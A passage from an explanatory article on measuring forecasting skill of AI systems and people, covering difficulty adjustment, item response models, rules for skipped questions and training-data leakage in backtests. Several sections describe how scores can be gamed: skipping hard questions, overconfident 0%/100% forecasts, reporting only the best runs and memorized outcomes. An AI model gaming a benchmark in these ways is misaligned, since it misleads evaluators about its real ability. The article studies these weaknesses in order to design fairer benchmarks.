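| Adjusted score (sum of the two) | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The drift can't change the order of two forecasters on any given day, because both get the same average difficulty, but it does change the apparent gap between them. The superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3, although neither set of forecasts had changed.

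Changes in average question difficulty also make progress over time hard to measure. The best AI system had an index of 75.8 on market questions in April, and a newer version of the same system, Cassi, had 76.6 in August. It looks as if the system gained less than one point while human performance collapsed. At April's average difficulty, the newer Cassi would have scored about 81.5, a gain of nearly six points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* was therefore right to treat Cassi's first place on market questions as a real change in ranking rather than a product of the scale.

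Dominus recommends reporting the difference from the market's score, which stays fixed once the questions have resolved. Dataset questions have no such fixed reference, but ForecastBench could at least choose one date's average difficulty and keep using it.

### When difficulty isn't the same for everyone

The two-way model assumes that a question that is 0.10 harder raises every forecaster's expected score by 0.10. This can't be true of everyone, because someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. In the earlier example, their adjusted score would be 0.30 if they answered E and S but 0.20 if they answered S and H. A forecaster with perfect foresight would get 0.05 on the first pair and −0.05 on the second. Both forecasters score 0.10 better on the harder pair for the same performance. ForecastBench counts a negative average as zero because a negative number has no real square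 root, though Murphy found that none of the leading systems needed this.

Dominus compared real forecasters' Brier scores with the market's error on the same questions and found that when the market's error rises by 1, the average forecaster's rises by about 0.67. Subtracting the market's full error therefore overcorrects by about a third of that error.

Subtracting the market's error from each forecaster's score can reverse a close ranking if harder questions raise forecasters' errors by less than they raise the market's. Suppose two forecasters share no questions and have raw average Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.17, while the market scored 0.10 on the first one's questions and 0.20 on the second one's. Subtracting the market's error puts the second ahead by 0.03. But if the extra difficulty raised forecasters' errors by only two-thirds as much as the market's, it explains 0.067 of the 0.07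 gap between their raw scores, and the first is ahead by about 0.003. Full subtraction therefore rewards a typical forecaster for choosing questions that are hard for the market, whereas raw Brier scores reward choosing easy ones.

Caution alone can make a forecaster's error rise less than the market's on hard questions, even if the forecaster knows nothing the market doesn't. Suppose the market gives an event a 95% chance and a forecaster always says 80%. If the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.0025 and the forecaster's is 0.04. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.9025 and 0.64. The market's error rises by 0.90 and the forecaster's by 0.60, two-thirds as much. A cautious forecaster therefore scores better relative to the market whenever, by chance, unusually many of the market's confident forecasts turn out wrong.

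This matters for the superforecasters because the market did worse than usual on their 57 resolved questions, with an error of 0.100 compared with 0.077 across all market questions. If the 0.67 figure applied to superforecasters, this difference would account for about 0.008 of their 0.017 lead, leaving 0.010.

Dominus reaches a more reassuring result by sorting questions by how close the price was to 50%, which is known in advance. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full set changes their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The calculation uses the 90 strongest entries, whose edge depends little on the price. The two results differ because the price measures only the difficulty visible beforehand, while the market's error also includes surprises. The market's poor result on 57 questions could easily come mostly from surprises. Strong forecasters usually stay fairly close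 to the price, so surprises should raise their error almost as much as the market's. The true correction is therefore probably well below 0.008, though there are too few questions to estimate it precisely.

Estimated question effects have a similar weakness on dataset questions, because systems use different tools. Some ForecastBench questions ask whether a French weather station will record a higher temperature on a later date. Murphy's agent, BLF, answers these with a statistical method based on past years' temperatures and has an index of 60.8. Cassi's index is 51.0, barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. On share prices, every system Murphy compared is close to 50. Temperature questions are therefore hard for Cassi and moderately easy for BLF, so a single difficulty estimate can't describe both. If a benchmark gave BLF an unusually large share of temperature questions, BLF's adjusted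 score would improve even though the system hadn't changed.

In Murphy's breakdown of the 12 set-ups, overall differences between questions and between set-ups left 35% of the variation unexplained. Some of this remainder is random variation between repeated runs, and some arises because different set-ups are good at different questions. Murphy's analysis doesn't separate the two, but if different strengths account for even a tenth of the remainder, they contribute 3.5% of the total variation, more than the 2.7% that comes from overall differences between the set-ups.

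The model also gives each question a single difficulty, regardless of when the forecast is made. This is harmless within a ForecastBench round, where all forecasts are due on the same date and the time left until a question resolves is part of its difficulty. But when forecasters choose their own dates, a single difficulty doesn't account for the advantage of forecasting later. In the rain example, the two-way model would subtract the same difficulty from Monday's and Friday's forecasts, so it would count the 0.09 gained by waiting for the radar as skill.

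## Models that estimate skill, difficulty and timing together

Statisticians developed item response theory to compare students who had answered different but overlapping sets of exam questions. It estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, much as the two-way model does for forecasters. Merkle and colleagues adapted it to probability forecasts and let each question become easier as its resolution approaches. In the rain example, the Friday forecaster must therefore be more accurate than the Monday forecaster to get the same ability estimate.

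### From exam answers to forecasts

The simplest version, the Rasch model, describes the chance p that a student answers a question correctly:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = θ − δ,

where θ is the student's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%.

A common extension also gives each question a discrimination parameter, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. With a discrimination of 2, a student one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly and a student one unit below has a 12% chance, so the question separates them well. With a discrimination of 0.5, their chances are 62% and 38%.

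Because forecasts are probabilities rather than right or wrong answers, Merkle and colleagues start from the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A 30% forecast for an event that doesn't happen therefore counts as 70%. They then use the probit function to put these probabilities on an open-ended scale, where higher is always better. The function turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. In their data, 0% and 100% become about −3 and 3.

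The full model is

transformed forecast = b0 + (b1 − b0) × exp(−b2 × t) + λθ + error,

where t is the number of days to resolution and θ is the forecaster's skill, which averages 0. The terms before λθ give the question's easiness, meaning the transformed forecast of a typical forecaster at that moment. Easiness starts near b0 long before resolution and reaches b1 at resolution, and b2 sets how quickly it changes. λ is how well the question separates skill. Each question has its own b0, b1, λ and amount of random error, but all questions share the same b2.

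Take a question with b0 = −0.5, b1 = 1.5 and b2 = 0.05.

| Days to resolution | Easiness | Typical probability for the true outcome | A 50% forecast compared with the typical one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.40 | 34% | +0.40 |
| 28 | −0.01 | 50% | +0.01 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 85% | −1.06 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 93% | −1.50 |

A forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on any of these days. In this model, it is better than the average forecast 60 days ahead, when most people lean the wrong way, and much worse than average five days ahead.

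Merkle and colleagues estimate all the unknowns at once, but the calculation for one forecaster is simple if the question's numbers are already known. If the random error has a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of skill is

Σ λ(transformed forecast − easiness) ÷ (1 + Σ λ²).

The 1 in the denominator comes from assuming that skill follows a standard normal distribution, and it keeps estimates close to average when there are few forecasts. Suppose λ is 0.3 and someone answers 50% on ten questions like the one above. If they make all ten forecasts 60 days ahead, their estimated skill is +0.63, better than about three-quarters of forecasters. If they make them five days ahead, it is −1.67, worse than about 95%.

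Similarly, two real forecasters had very different average Brier scores but about the same estimated skill. The one with the worse score had made many of their bad forecasts long before the questions resolved.

### What the tournament data showed

The data come from the Good Judgment Project between September 2011 and April 2013. Of the 1,593 participants, Merkle and colleagues used the 241 who had answered nearly all of 133 binary questions.

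All but one of the questions became easier over time (b1 was higher than b0), but at very different rates. Of three questions picked at random, the easiest and the hardest at 80 days before resolution were equally easy by the end, so a fixed correction per day of horizon would be wrong for both.

The estimates for very early forecasts are less trustworthy. Merkle and colleagues rescaled time to help the fitting procedure converge quickly. The rescaling left few data points far from resolution, which they acknowledge makes b0 harder to estimate accurately.

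Merkle and colleagues also asked two experts to rate how surprising each outcome would have been when the question was written. Questions with surprising outcomes should be harder, but the correlation between surprise and easiness was only −0.09. This may be partly because the correlation used each question's easiness at resolution, by which time many outcomes were no longer surprising.

Merkle and colleagues deleted 30% of the forecasts at random, fitted their model to the rest and predicted the deleted ones. The model explained 43% of the variation in the deleted forecasts. A model with only question effects explained about 15%, and one with only forecaster effects explained about 5%.

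Neither of these simpler models includes time or combines questions with forecasters, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the easiness curves. A comparison with the two-way model, with and without a time term, would have been more informative. The test also measures how well the model predicts what people said rather than who has foresight.

**Judging newcomers from ten forecasts.** The other test is closer to what a benchmark needs. Merkle and colleagues kept only ten random forecasts from each of a tenth of the forecasters, estimated their skill, and compared those estimates with ones based on 66 other forecasts by the same people. They repeated this 20 times.

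| Measure | Average rank correlation between early and later estimates |
|---|---|
| Raw Brier score | 0.48 |
| Brier score standardised within each question | 0.59 |
| Item response model | 0.73 |

The order was the same in all 20 repetitions. But the test only checked how well each measure predicted its own later values, and a measure can be very consistent without capturing foresight. How often people say 100%, for example, is probably a stable habit. A fairer test would use all three early measures to predict the same later result, such as a Brier score on questions that everyone answered at the same time.

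The model's consistency may also come more from how it handles large errors than from timing. Its skill estimates had a rank correlation of −0.84 with forecasters' median Brier scores, but only −0.43 with their mean Brier scores. The correlations are negative because lower Brier scores are better. The size of a forecaster's worst errors doesn't affect the median, but with only ten forecasts, one very bad error can dominate the mean.

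### Why the model favours bold forecasters

The forecaster with the best Brier score in the tournament avoided extreme errors and gave moderate probabilities when unsure. The forecaster with the highest estimated skill often gave probabilities of 0% or 100% and was often right, even on the hardest questions. Merkle and colleagues find it appealing that the model rewards people who take risks, but warn that it may not penalize confident errors enough.

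The problem appears when Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100% for events with a true probability of 60%. Bob's transformed forecast is 3 when the event happens and −3 when it doesn't, which averages 0.60. Alice's is 0.25 or −0.25, which averages 0.05. If λ is 0.3 on every question, the model's skill estimate after 100 such questions will be about 1.6 units higher for Bob than for Alice. Alice correctly gets the better Brier score.

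Skill estimates from this model are therefore not proper scores. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their measure to absolute error. A forecaster who thinks an event is more likely than not gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. The tournament's participants had no reason to exploit this, since nobody ranked them by the model, but a benchmark that published such estimates would encourage developers to make their systems overconfident.

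Merkle and colleagues also tried a version that sorts forecasts into five categories: 0%, 1–49%, 50%, 51–99% and 100%. Its skill estimates correlated at 0.87 with the original ones. They take this as a sign that the trouble with extreme forecasts has little effect on the results. But because the second version treats 51% and 99% the same, the correlation could equally mean that both versions mainly reward people who say 0% or 100% and turn out to be right.

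*An IRT forecasting model* (2017) takes a different approach and builds the item response model on proper scoring rules.

### Item response models for language models

Researchers already use item response theory for ordinary AI benchmarks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates the difficulty and discrimination of test questions from existing models' answers and uses these estimates to measure a new model's ability. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues use the theory to predict more efficiently how performance grows with scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to forecasting because it fits models' probabilities as well as their right and wrong answers, but its questions are from school and university subjects.

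Merkle and colleagues point out that forecasting questions, unlike exam questions, can't be reused once their difficulty is known, because everyone knows the answer by the time there is enough data to estimate the difficulty. A live forecasting benchmark therefore has to estimate the difficulty of each new question from the same forecasts it is scoring.

Prophet Arena has applied item response theory to language-model forecasters, but without a timing term. Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, describes a variant of the 2017 model that estimates each system's ability and each event's difficulty and discrimination. The model's documentation, *src.pm_rank.model.irt*, lists no parameter for days to resolution. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, estimate people's skill while accounting for when they forecast, but there appears to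 be no published equivalent for language models.

Li says the method needs more events and models than a simple average, and keeps the plain Brier score as the default. Yang and colleagues likewise rank Prophet Arena's models by Brier score, calibration and market return.

Unlike Merkle and colleagues' model, which rewards overconfidence, Prophet Arena's version can reward underconfidence, so it isn't fully proper either. By default, it sorts scores into six equal bins before fitting the model. If an event happens, forecasts of 70% and 99% have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.0001, which fall into the same bin. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.98, which fall into different bins. A forecaster who is 99% sure therefore does slightly better on average by saying 70%.

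Li also suggests using the estimated discriminations as weights in an average Brier score, so that informative questions count more. Weights fixed in advance would be harmless, but these depend on how the questions turned out. In the tournament data, questions with surprising outcomes tended to have lower discrimination, so they would count less. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the question counts half as much if it doesn't happen. The best report is then 89%, because the penalty for a high forecast is halved when the event doesn't happen.

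PyPI's *PM-RANK*, the download page for Prophet Arena's scoring software, gives example code that treats the first of two returned lists as the discriminations, but according to the documentation, that list contains the difficulties. If the documentation is right, anyone who copies the example will weight questions by difficulty instead of discrimination.

Benchmarks that set the forecasting dates can account for timing more simply by treating each combination of question and date as a separate question. The model then estimates how easy the question was on each date, without assuming that easiness follows a particular curve. But forecasts made on several dates are scored against the same result, so a single surprising outcome would count several times. Merkle and colleagues' model has the same weakness, because it treats a forecaster's updates as independent after accounting for easiness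 and skill.

Estimating skill, difficulty and timing together may add little when all models answer the same questions on the same dates, because plain Brier rankings on ForecastBench are already fairly stable, according to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*.

### How much overlap the model needs

Like the two-way model, an item response model needs forecasters and questions to be linked. Merkle and colleagues say that usually everyone must have answered at least one common question, or some people must have answered every question. It can be enough, though, for each forecaster's questions to overlap with other people's. They recommend giving newcomers some practice questions that everyone else has answered, or keeping a group of committed forecasters who answer everything. An AI benchmark can do the second fairly cheaply by running a few fixed models on every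 question.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, tested how well these models handle missing data. In one simulation, eight security products were tested against six types of cyberattack, with a third of the combinations missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, while the best faced mostly hard ones. Ranking by simple averages correlated at 0.81 with the true ranking, while an item response model recovered it exactly. Kang required at least two items for each system and three systems for each item.

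Those minimums are far too low for forecasting. Kang simulated 500 trials for each combination of product and attack, but a forecasting question resolves only once. Kang also used the same kind of model to generate the data and to fit it, so the model's assumptions were guaranteed to hold.

The formula for estimated skill can be used to better estimate how many forecasts are necessary. In the tournament, forecaster effects explained about 5% of the variation, and the full model left 57% unexplained. The ratio of the first figure to the second is roughly 0.09, which matches the λ of 0.3 used above. With that λ and the questions' numbers known exactly, the uncertainty in a forecaster's skill shrinks as follows.

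| Forecasts | Standard deviation of the skill estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

Two forecasts reveal almost nothing. Even after 100 each, two forecasters whose skill differs by half a unit would be hard to tell apart.

Estimating each question's discrimination also takes many forecasters. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues fitted an item response model to 1,194 people's forecasts. When they checked whether the question estimates were stable over a month, they fixed every discrimination at 1 because estimating discrimination reliably takes larger samples. Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena results cover only 23 models, and several of those are versions of the same model.

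A model with a timing term also needs some forecasters who answer both early and late. Suppose AI systems forecast only in the last week and people forecast only in the months before. The late forecasts will be better, but the model can't separate the AI systems' skill from the advantage of forecasting when the questions have become easier.

The model still assumes that time helps everyone equally. A language model without search doesn't see later news, so one skill estimate can't describe both its early and late forecasts. Merkle and colleagues suggest estimating several kinds of skill for each forecaster, including one for long-range forecasts, but such models are harder to fit.

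**Missing forecasts.** The model also assumes that forecasts are missing at random, meaning that whether a forecast is missing is unrelated to how well it would have done. This assumption fails if good forecasters can pick out easy questions. Merkle and colleagues thought it probably failed in the full tournament data, so they kept only the 241 people who had answered nearly every question. In the test with ten forecasts, they chose the ten at random. They therefore never tested the model on people who had chosen their own questions, although comparing such people is one of its main purposes.

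One proposed remedy is to estimate a second trait for each forecaster, the tendency to respond, and let it influence both the forecasts and which ones are missing. For AI systems, why forecasts are missing matters more than how many are missing. If a system missed last year's questions because it didn't exist yet, its score is distorted little, but a system that fails to answer when it is unsure will look better than it is.

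## What happens when forecasters choose their questions

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster faces ten questions, five about events with a 95% chance of happening and five about events with a 60% chance. Answering all ten gives an expected Brier score of 0.144. Answering only the five easy ones gives a better score, 0.048, with no more skill. If the organisers fill in 50% for the five missing forecasts, the score becomes 0.149. This removes the gain from skipping, but the score is only 0.005 worse than if the forecaster had answered every question.

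Sempere and Lawsen calculate which questions forecasters have an incentive to skip when organisers don't fill the gaps left by skipped questions. If a forecaster's average Brier score is p(1 − p), answering a question with a true probability between p and 1 − p will on average make it worse, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. For an average of 0.144, that range is about 17% to 83%, and it widens as the average improves. After the five easy questions, the average is 0.048, and only events with a chance below 5% or above 95% are worth forecasting. A 60% forecast would worsen that average whatever happens, because it can't score better than 0.16.

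### Stale crowds, short records and refusals

Some leaderboards, including those described in Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, rank people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. This removes the reward for picking easy questions, because the crowd finds them easy too, but it also rewards forecasters for finding questions where the crowd's forecast is out of date.

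On Metaculus, most forecasts on a neglected question may predate the latest news. Suppose the other forecasts are all at 20% when a report makes the event almost certain. If the event happens, a newcomer who forecasts 95% earns Peer points at a rate of 156 for as long as the others stay at 20%. Earning those points takes attention to the news but little judgement. Metaculus has considered a leaderboard based on spot Peer scores, and notes that such a leaderboard would not reward people for finding stale questions.

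Copying the crowd's forecast can make it stale. Sempere and Lawsen observe that people who copy it on many questions to collect points rarely come back to update, so the crowd's forecast takes longer to reflect news.

A forecaster can also look good by answering very few questions. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky.

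Language models sometimes decline to answer. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 ForecastBench questions to four models, using 38 different prompts, and didn't repeat a query if a model refused. The share of missing forecasts ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 405B to 4.3% for GPT-4o. One prompt, which told the models not to give a forecast if they believed they couldn't, accounted for 38% of all refusals. The models refused about 160 of the 400 queries that used this prompt, compared with less than 2% of the rest, so a single instruction can cut coverage to about 60%.

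On the questions they answered, the models were no more accurate with this prompt than with the plain one. This doesn't show whether they refused the right questions. That would require checking how the same models scored on the refused questions under the plain prompt.

Software failures can also make a system miss questions. Wilson and Bash, who analysed Metaculus's AI tournament for the first quarter of 2025, quote a bot maker whose bot missed many questions because of technical glitches. Random failures do little harm, but a system that runs out of time on complicated questions in effect skips the hard ones.

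### Publishing only the good runs

A developer can also choose which results to report after seeing them. Sempere and Lawsen point out that there are many competitions on many platforms, and that forecasters can decide which results to publicise. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a system, and luck moves each version's average Brier score with a standard deviation of 0.01. If their luck is independent, the version with the best score will on average look 0.015 better than it is. Rules about missing questions can't correct this, because all ten versions may have answered every question.

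People who expect to publicise only their wins also have a reason to gamble. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with ten questions and counted how often different kinds of forecaster reached the top five. The most successful were skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and moved their forecast at random to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five least often. Unskilled forecasters did better than them because their larger errors sometimes happened to move their forecasts closer to the actual outcome.

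ForecastBench makes it harder to hide poor results. Bastani and colleagues explain that the benchmark publishes every set of forecasts a day after the team submits it, so a team can't withdraw its forecasts once the outcomes are known. But some teams have several entries and some entries are anonymous, so a developer could still announce its best entry and not mention the others. Publishing the number of entries from each team would help readers allow for this.

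### What each rule rewards

The table extends the opening example by adding a crowd. The crowd also says 95% on the easy questions, but it still says 80% on the hard ones, although news has lowered their chance to 60%. The forecaster's edge is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a higher edge is better.

| Rule | Answers all ten | Answers only the easy five | Answers only the hard five |
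|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on answered questions | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.240 |
| Average Brier score, gaps filled with 50% | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.245 |
| Average Brier score, gaps filled with the crowd's forecast | 0.144 | 0.164 | 0.144 |
| Average edge on answered questions | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total edge | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The simplest remedy, which Sempere and Lawsen recommend, is to require every forecaster to answer every question. This suits AI systems, since answering another question takes them little extra work, but people with limited time may drop out or submit careless forecasts.

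ForecastBench's designers wanted every model to answer every question, but according to Dominus, models need only 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard, and missing forecasts count as 50%. A model can therefore miss 25 questions in a set of 500. If it would otherwise average 0.10, missing 25 typical questions worsens its score by 0.0075, more than a third of the gap that once separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters.

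As with missing days, a well-calibrated system can't expect to gain by skipping questions that are then filled in with 50%, but an overconfident one can. A system that would have scored 0.35 on its worst 25 questions improves its overall average by 0.005 if it leaves them blank. The 95% minimum keeps this gain small.

**Filling gaps with the crowd's forecast.** Sempere and Lawsen also suggest treating everyone as having forecast the crowd's median until they make a forecast of their own. This gives the same ranking as the total edge over that median, because

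crowd-filled average = crowd's average − total edge ÷ number of questions.

Either way, skipping a question doesn't hurt forecasters' scores if they agree with the crowd, but it does if they leave a bad crowd forecast uncorrected. In the table, someone who ignores the five outdated forecasts scores 0.164 instead of 0.144. Sempere and Lawsen see one drawback in crowd filling, which is that it doesn't reward the first people to forecast a question.

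Crowd filling has a bigger drawback for AI benchmarks. Most ForecastBench entries score no better than the market price on the due date, so if the benchmark filled gaps with that price, these entries could do at least as well on market questions by leaving them all blank. Crowd filling therefore needs a minimum coverage requirement too.

Metaculus ranks tournament participants by the sum of their Peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. As with missing days, copying the crowd scores better than skipping a question. An older points system also rewarded volume. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, judged that a new user could reach the top 100 under that system within a few months by thoughtlessly copying the crowd.

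Prizes are proportional to the square of a forecaster's summed scores, so someone who keeps the same average but answers twice as many questions gets four times the share of the prize money. This is a strong reason to answer every question, but it mixes skill with volume. A bot that averages 5 points on 400 questions totals 2,000, ahead of a person who averages 20 points on 80 questions and totals 1,600.

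Wilson and Bash defend ranking bots by the sum of their scores because it encourages participation and leaves less uncertainty about a bot's true average. In their tournament, some bots had averages high enough for the top five but had answered too few questions to get there. Ranking by the sum is reasonable when only bots compete, since they can all answer every question if their software works, but it is less fair to people who have jobs and limited time to forecast.

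Some platforms rank forecasters by their averages but require a minimum number of forecasts. The Social Science Prediction Platform, where people forecast the results of research studies, ranks users by average error once they have made ten numeric forecasts across at least five studies. Metaculus tried a minimum of 30 questions and found that all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. When it moved the threshold, the winners were again people who had barely passed it. This would be expected if luck plays a large part, since averages vary most among people who have answered the fewest questions.

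Metaculus then gave everyone with fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each with a score of zero, to reach 40. The current rule, set out in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, is similar but takes coverage into account:

score = sum of Peer scores ÷ total coverage, with a total below 30 counted as 30.

A forecaster who averages 60 points on five questions with full coverage scores 10, while one who averages 20 on 30 questions scores 20. Forecasters below the 30-question minimum can therefore expect to raise their score by answering any question on which they expect a positive score. Once they reach the minimum, a forecaster who averages 20 points does better to skip a question on which they expect only 10, even though answering would improve the crowd's forecast.

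In an extreme example from Sempere and Lawsen, the crowd puts an event at 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. Forecasting 0% gives an edge over the crowd of just 0.0025, at most a tenth of the average edge the two had seen from good forecasters. If scores are averaged, the forecaster does better to keep this knowledge private, whereas any positive edge helps if they are summed.

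Comparing forecasters only on questions they all answered prevents anyone from gaining by skipping questions. Wilson and Bash compared a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the 96 questions that both had answered, out of 424 in the bot tournament. The bots trailed by 17.7 points per question (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 28.3). The interval is wide because the comparison uses less than a quarter of the bots' questions.

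Comparing systems only on the questions they all answered discards more questions as the number of systems grows. If 20 models each miss a random 4% of questions, only 44% of the questions have forecasts from all 20. This restriction can also hide refusals. In the opening example, a forecaster who answers only the five easy questions will tie with one who answers all ten, because the comparison covers only those five. Wilson and Bash's comparison largely avoids this problem because Metaculus, not the bots, decided which questions the professionals would get.

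### One bot against 1,130 people and against 54

Metaculus enters some of its own bots in the Metaculus Cup, a recurring tournament open to the public. Their ranking depends heavily on which people they are compared with.

| Cup | Bot's rank | Rank as a share of all human participants | Rank as a share of those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | top 7% of 551 | top 73% of 51 |
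| Fall 2025 | 23rd | top 4% of 539 | top 55% of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | top 3% of 1,130 | top 61% of 54 |

In spring 2026 the bot, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd both overall and against the 54 people who had answered over 75% of the questions. If both ranks are right, everyone who beat it was among those 54. That is plausible when the ranking adds up scores, because someone who answered a tenth of the questions would need about ten times the bot's average to overtake it. The bot's finish in the top 3% therefore partly reflects how consistently it answered questions, which fewer than 5% of the people matched.

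Wilson and Bash give a similar warning about an earlier cup. A bot running OpenAI's o1 came 25th out of 617 participants, but many of them had answered only one question.

However, the 61% figure probably understates the bot's standing among people. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones. The 54 are therefore likely to be better than the average participant, so a bot slightly below the middle of that group could be well above the middle of all participants.

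Merkle and colleagues use this pattern to improve their estimates of people's ability. It would be a poor guide to the ability of AI systems, because the number of questions a system answers depends on its budget and on whether its software works. Developers could also raise a system's estimated ability just by having it answer every question.

### Why adjusting for difficulty doesn't help

The difficulty adjustments in earlier sections correct for forecasters choosing questions that are easy for everyone, but the adjustments fail when forecasters know which questions they themselves will answer accurately and choose those.

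Suppose public information gives each of ten events a 60% chance. One forecaster also has private information about five of them, and expects a score of 0.09 on those questions and 0.24 on the other five. All the other forecasters say 60% and expect 0.24 on every question, so any method will rate the ten as equally difficult. If the informed forecaster answers all ten, their expected average is 0.165, which is 0.075 better than the others' 0.24. If they answer only the five they have private information about, it is 0.09, which is 0.15 better. Choosing questions has doubled their difficulty-adjusted advantage without adding to their knowledge.

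In the two-way model, a forecaster's private information about a particular question belongs in the remainder, ε_ij. The model assumes that this term is unrelated to which questions the forecaster answers. A forecaster who answers only when the term is favourable breaks that assumption, and the benefit inflates the estimate of their general skill, α_i.

More data from other forecasters won't reveal the mistake, because for them the ten questions are equally hard. Only the forecaster's own answers to the skipped questions could reveal it, and those don't exist. Using the market price as the reference has the same problem. An item response model does too, unless its assumptions about why forecasts are missing happen to be right.

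An AI system doesn't need much self-knowledge to benefit from choosing its questions. For example, its developer could have it submit a forecast only when a search returns several recent articles.

Filling in forecasts for the skipped questions removes the advantage of choosing here, because it scores the forecaster on all ten. If the filled-in forecast is 50%, answering only the favourable five gives a score of 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.165 from answering everything. If it is the crowd's 60%, the score is also 0.165, because the forecaster had nothing to add to the crowd's forecast on those questions.

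### When declining to forecast is a skill

Sempere and Lawsen argue that organisers shouldn't reward people for seeking out easy questions, because the people who need forecasts need them on hard questions too. But they accept that forecasters may use their attention well by skipping questions where they can't improve on the crowd.

Whether declining is useful depends on what the user would do without the forecast. Someone who can fall back on a market price benefits from a system that answers only when it can improve on that price, and may be misled by one that always answers. Trading already works this way. For example, under the betting rule that Gu and colleagues derive from the Brier score, an agent that agrees with the market bets nothing. If there is no market price or crowd forecast to fall back on, declining leaves the user with nothing, and filling in the missing forecast with 50%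 is more appropriate.

Users can't tell from a probability alone when to prefer the fallback. A system may forecast 60% after extensive research or because it has found nothing useful. Organisers have tried to collect this information separately, with little success so far. Metaculus told a user who wanted a way to express confidence in a forecast that the Good Judgment Project had tried something similar and abandoned it because it didn't work.

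Metaculus has considered letting people decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether the question will count towards their average score, with no option to change this later. People could then forecast on other questions without risking their average, but the average would cover only questions they had picked.

An AI benchmark could instead require a system to forecast every question and state at the same time whether each forecast should be used. Suppose that in the last example the system wrongly says 80% on the five questions where it has no private information and the crowd's 60% is correct. Its average score over all ten questions is then 0.185. If it declines those five and the crowd's forecasts replace its own, the average improves to 0.165. The difference of 0.02 is the value of knowing when to decline. A system that declined five questions at random would score 0.213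 on average, worse than if it had answered all ten.

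## When the model already knows the outcome

Subtracting the market's score, adjusting for difficulty and requiring an answer to every question work only if forecasters don't know how the questions turned out. In a backtest, a language model's training text may include reports published after the forecast date, which could reveal the outcomes. Comparing the model with the market price on that date doesn't help, because a model that has memorized the results will easily beat the old price, and its advantage will look like foresight.

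### How little a model has to remember

The model doesn't need to have seen the question itself. If a backtest asks, as of early 2023, whether a country will enter a recession that year, any later article about the country's economy can help. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe such a memory as a pull from the model's honest forecast towards the outcome. If it moves the forecast a share w of the way, the Brier score falls by

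honest Brier score × w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would forecast 40% without any memory of the outcome, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a 75% reduction. Moving the forecast only 30% of the way, to 58%, still reduces the score by 51%.

The formula also implies that leakage improves scores most when the honest forecast would have been badly wrong, which is on surprising outcomes, where a good forecast is most impressive. If the honest forecast would have given 95% to an event that happens, leakage can improve the score by only 0.0025.

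Remembering outcomes from training can also make a newer model look like a better forecaster than an older one. Suppose two models would both average a Brier score of 0.20 on questions that resolved during 2025 if neither remembered any outcomes. The older model's training text ends in December 2024 and the newer one's in June 2025, by which time half of the questions had resolved. If memory moves the newer model's forecasts 30% of the way to the outcome on that half, it averages 0.098 there and 0.149 overall, a lead of 0.051 without better judgement. Its more recent information would also legitimately help it on the other half, as the radar helped Friday's rain forecaster.

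### Why stated cutoffs are unreliable

Researchers usually try to avoid leakage by testing a model on questions that resolved after its training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. In one of their examples, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it was unaware of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that the training data included later material, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

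A stated cutoff may also cover only the first stage of training. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, the training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 for the first stage and to May 2026 for later stages. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Developers also define their published dates differently, as Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *FinCutBench*.

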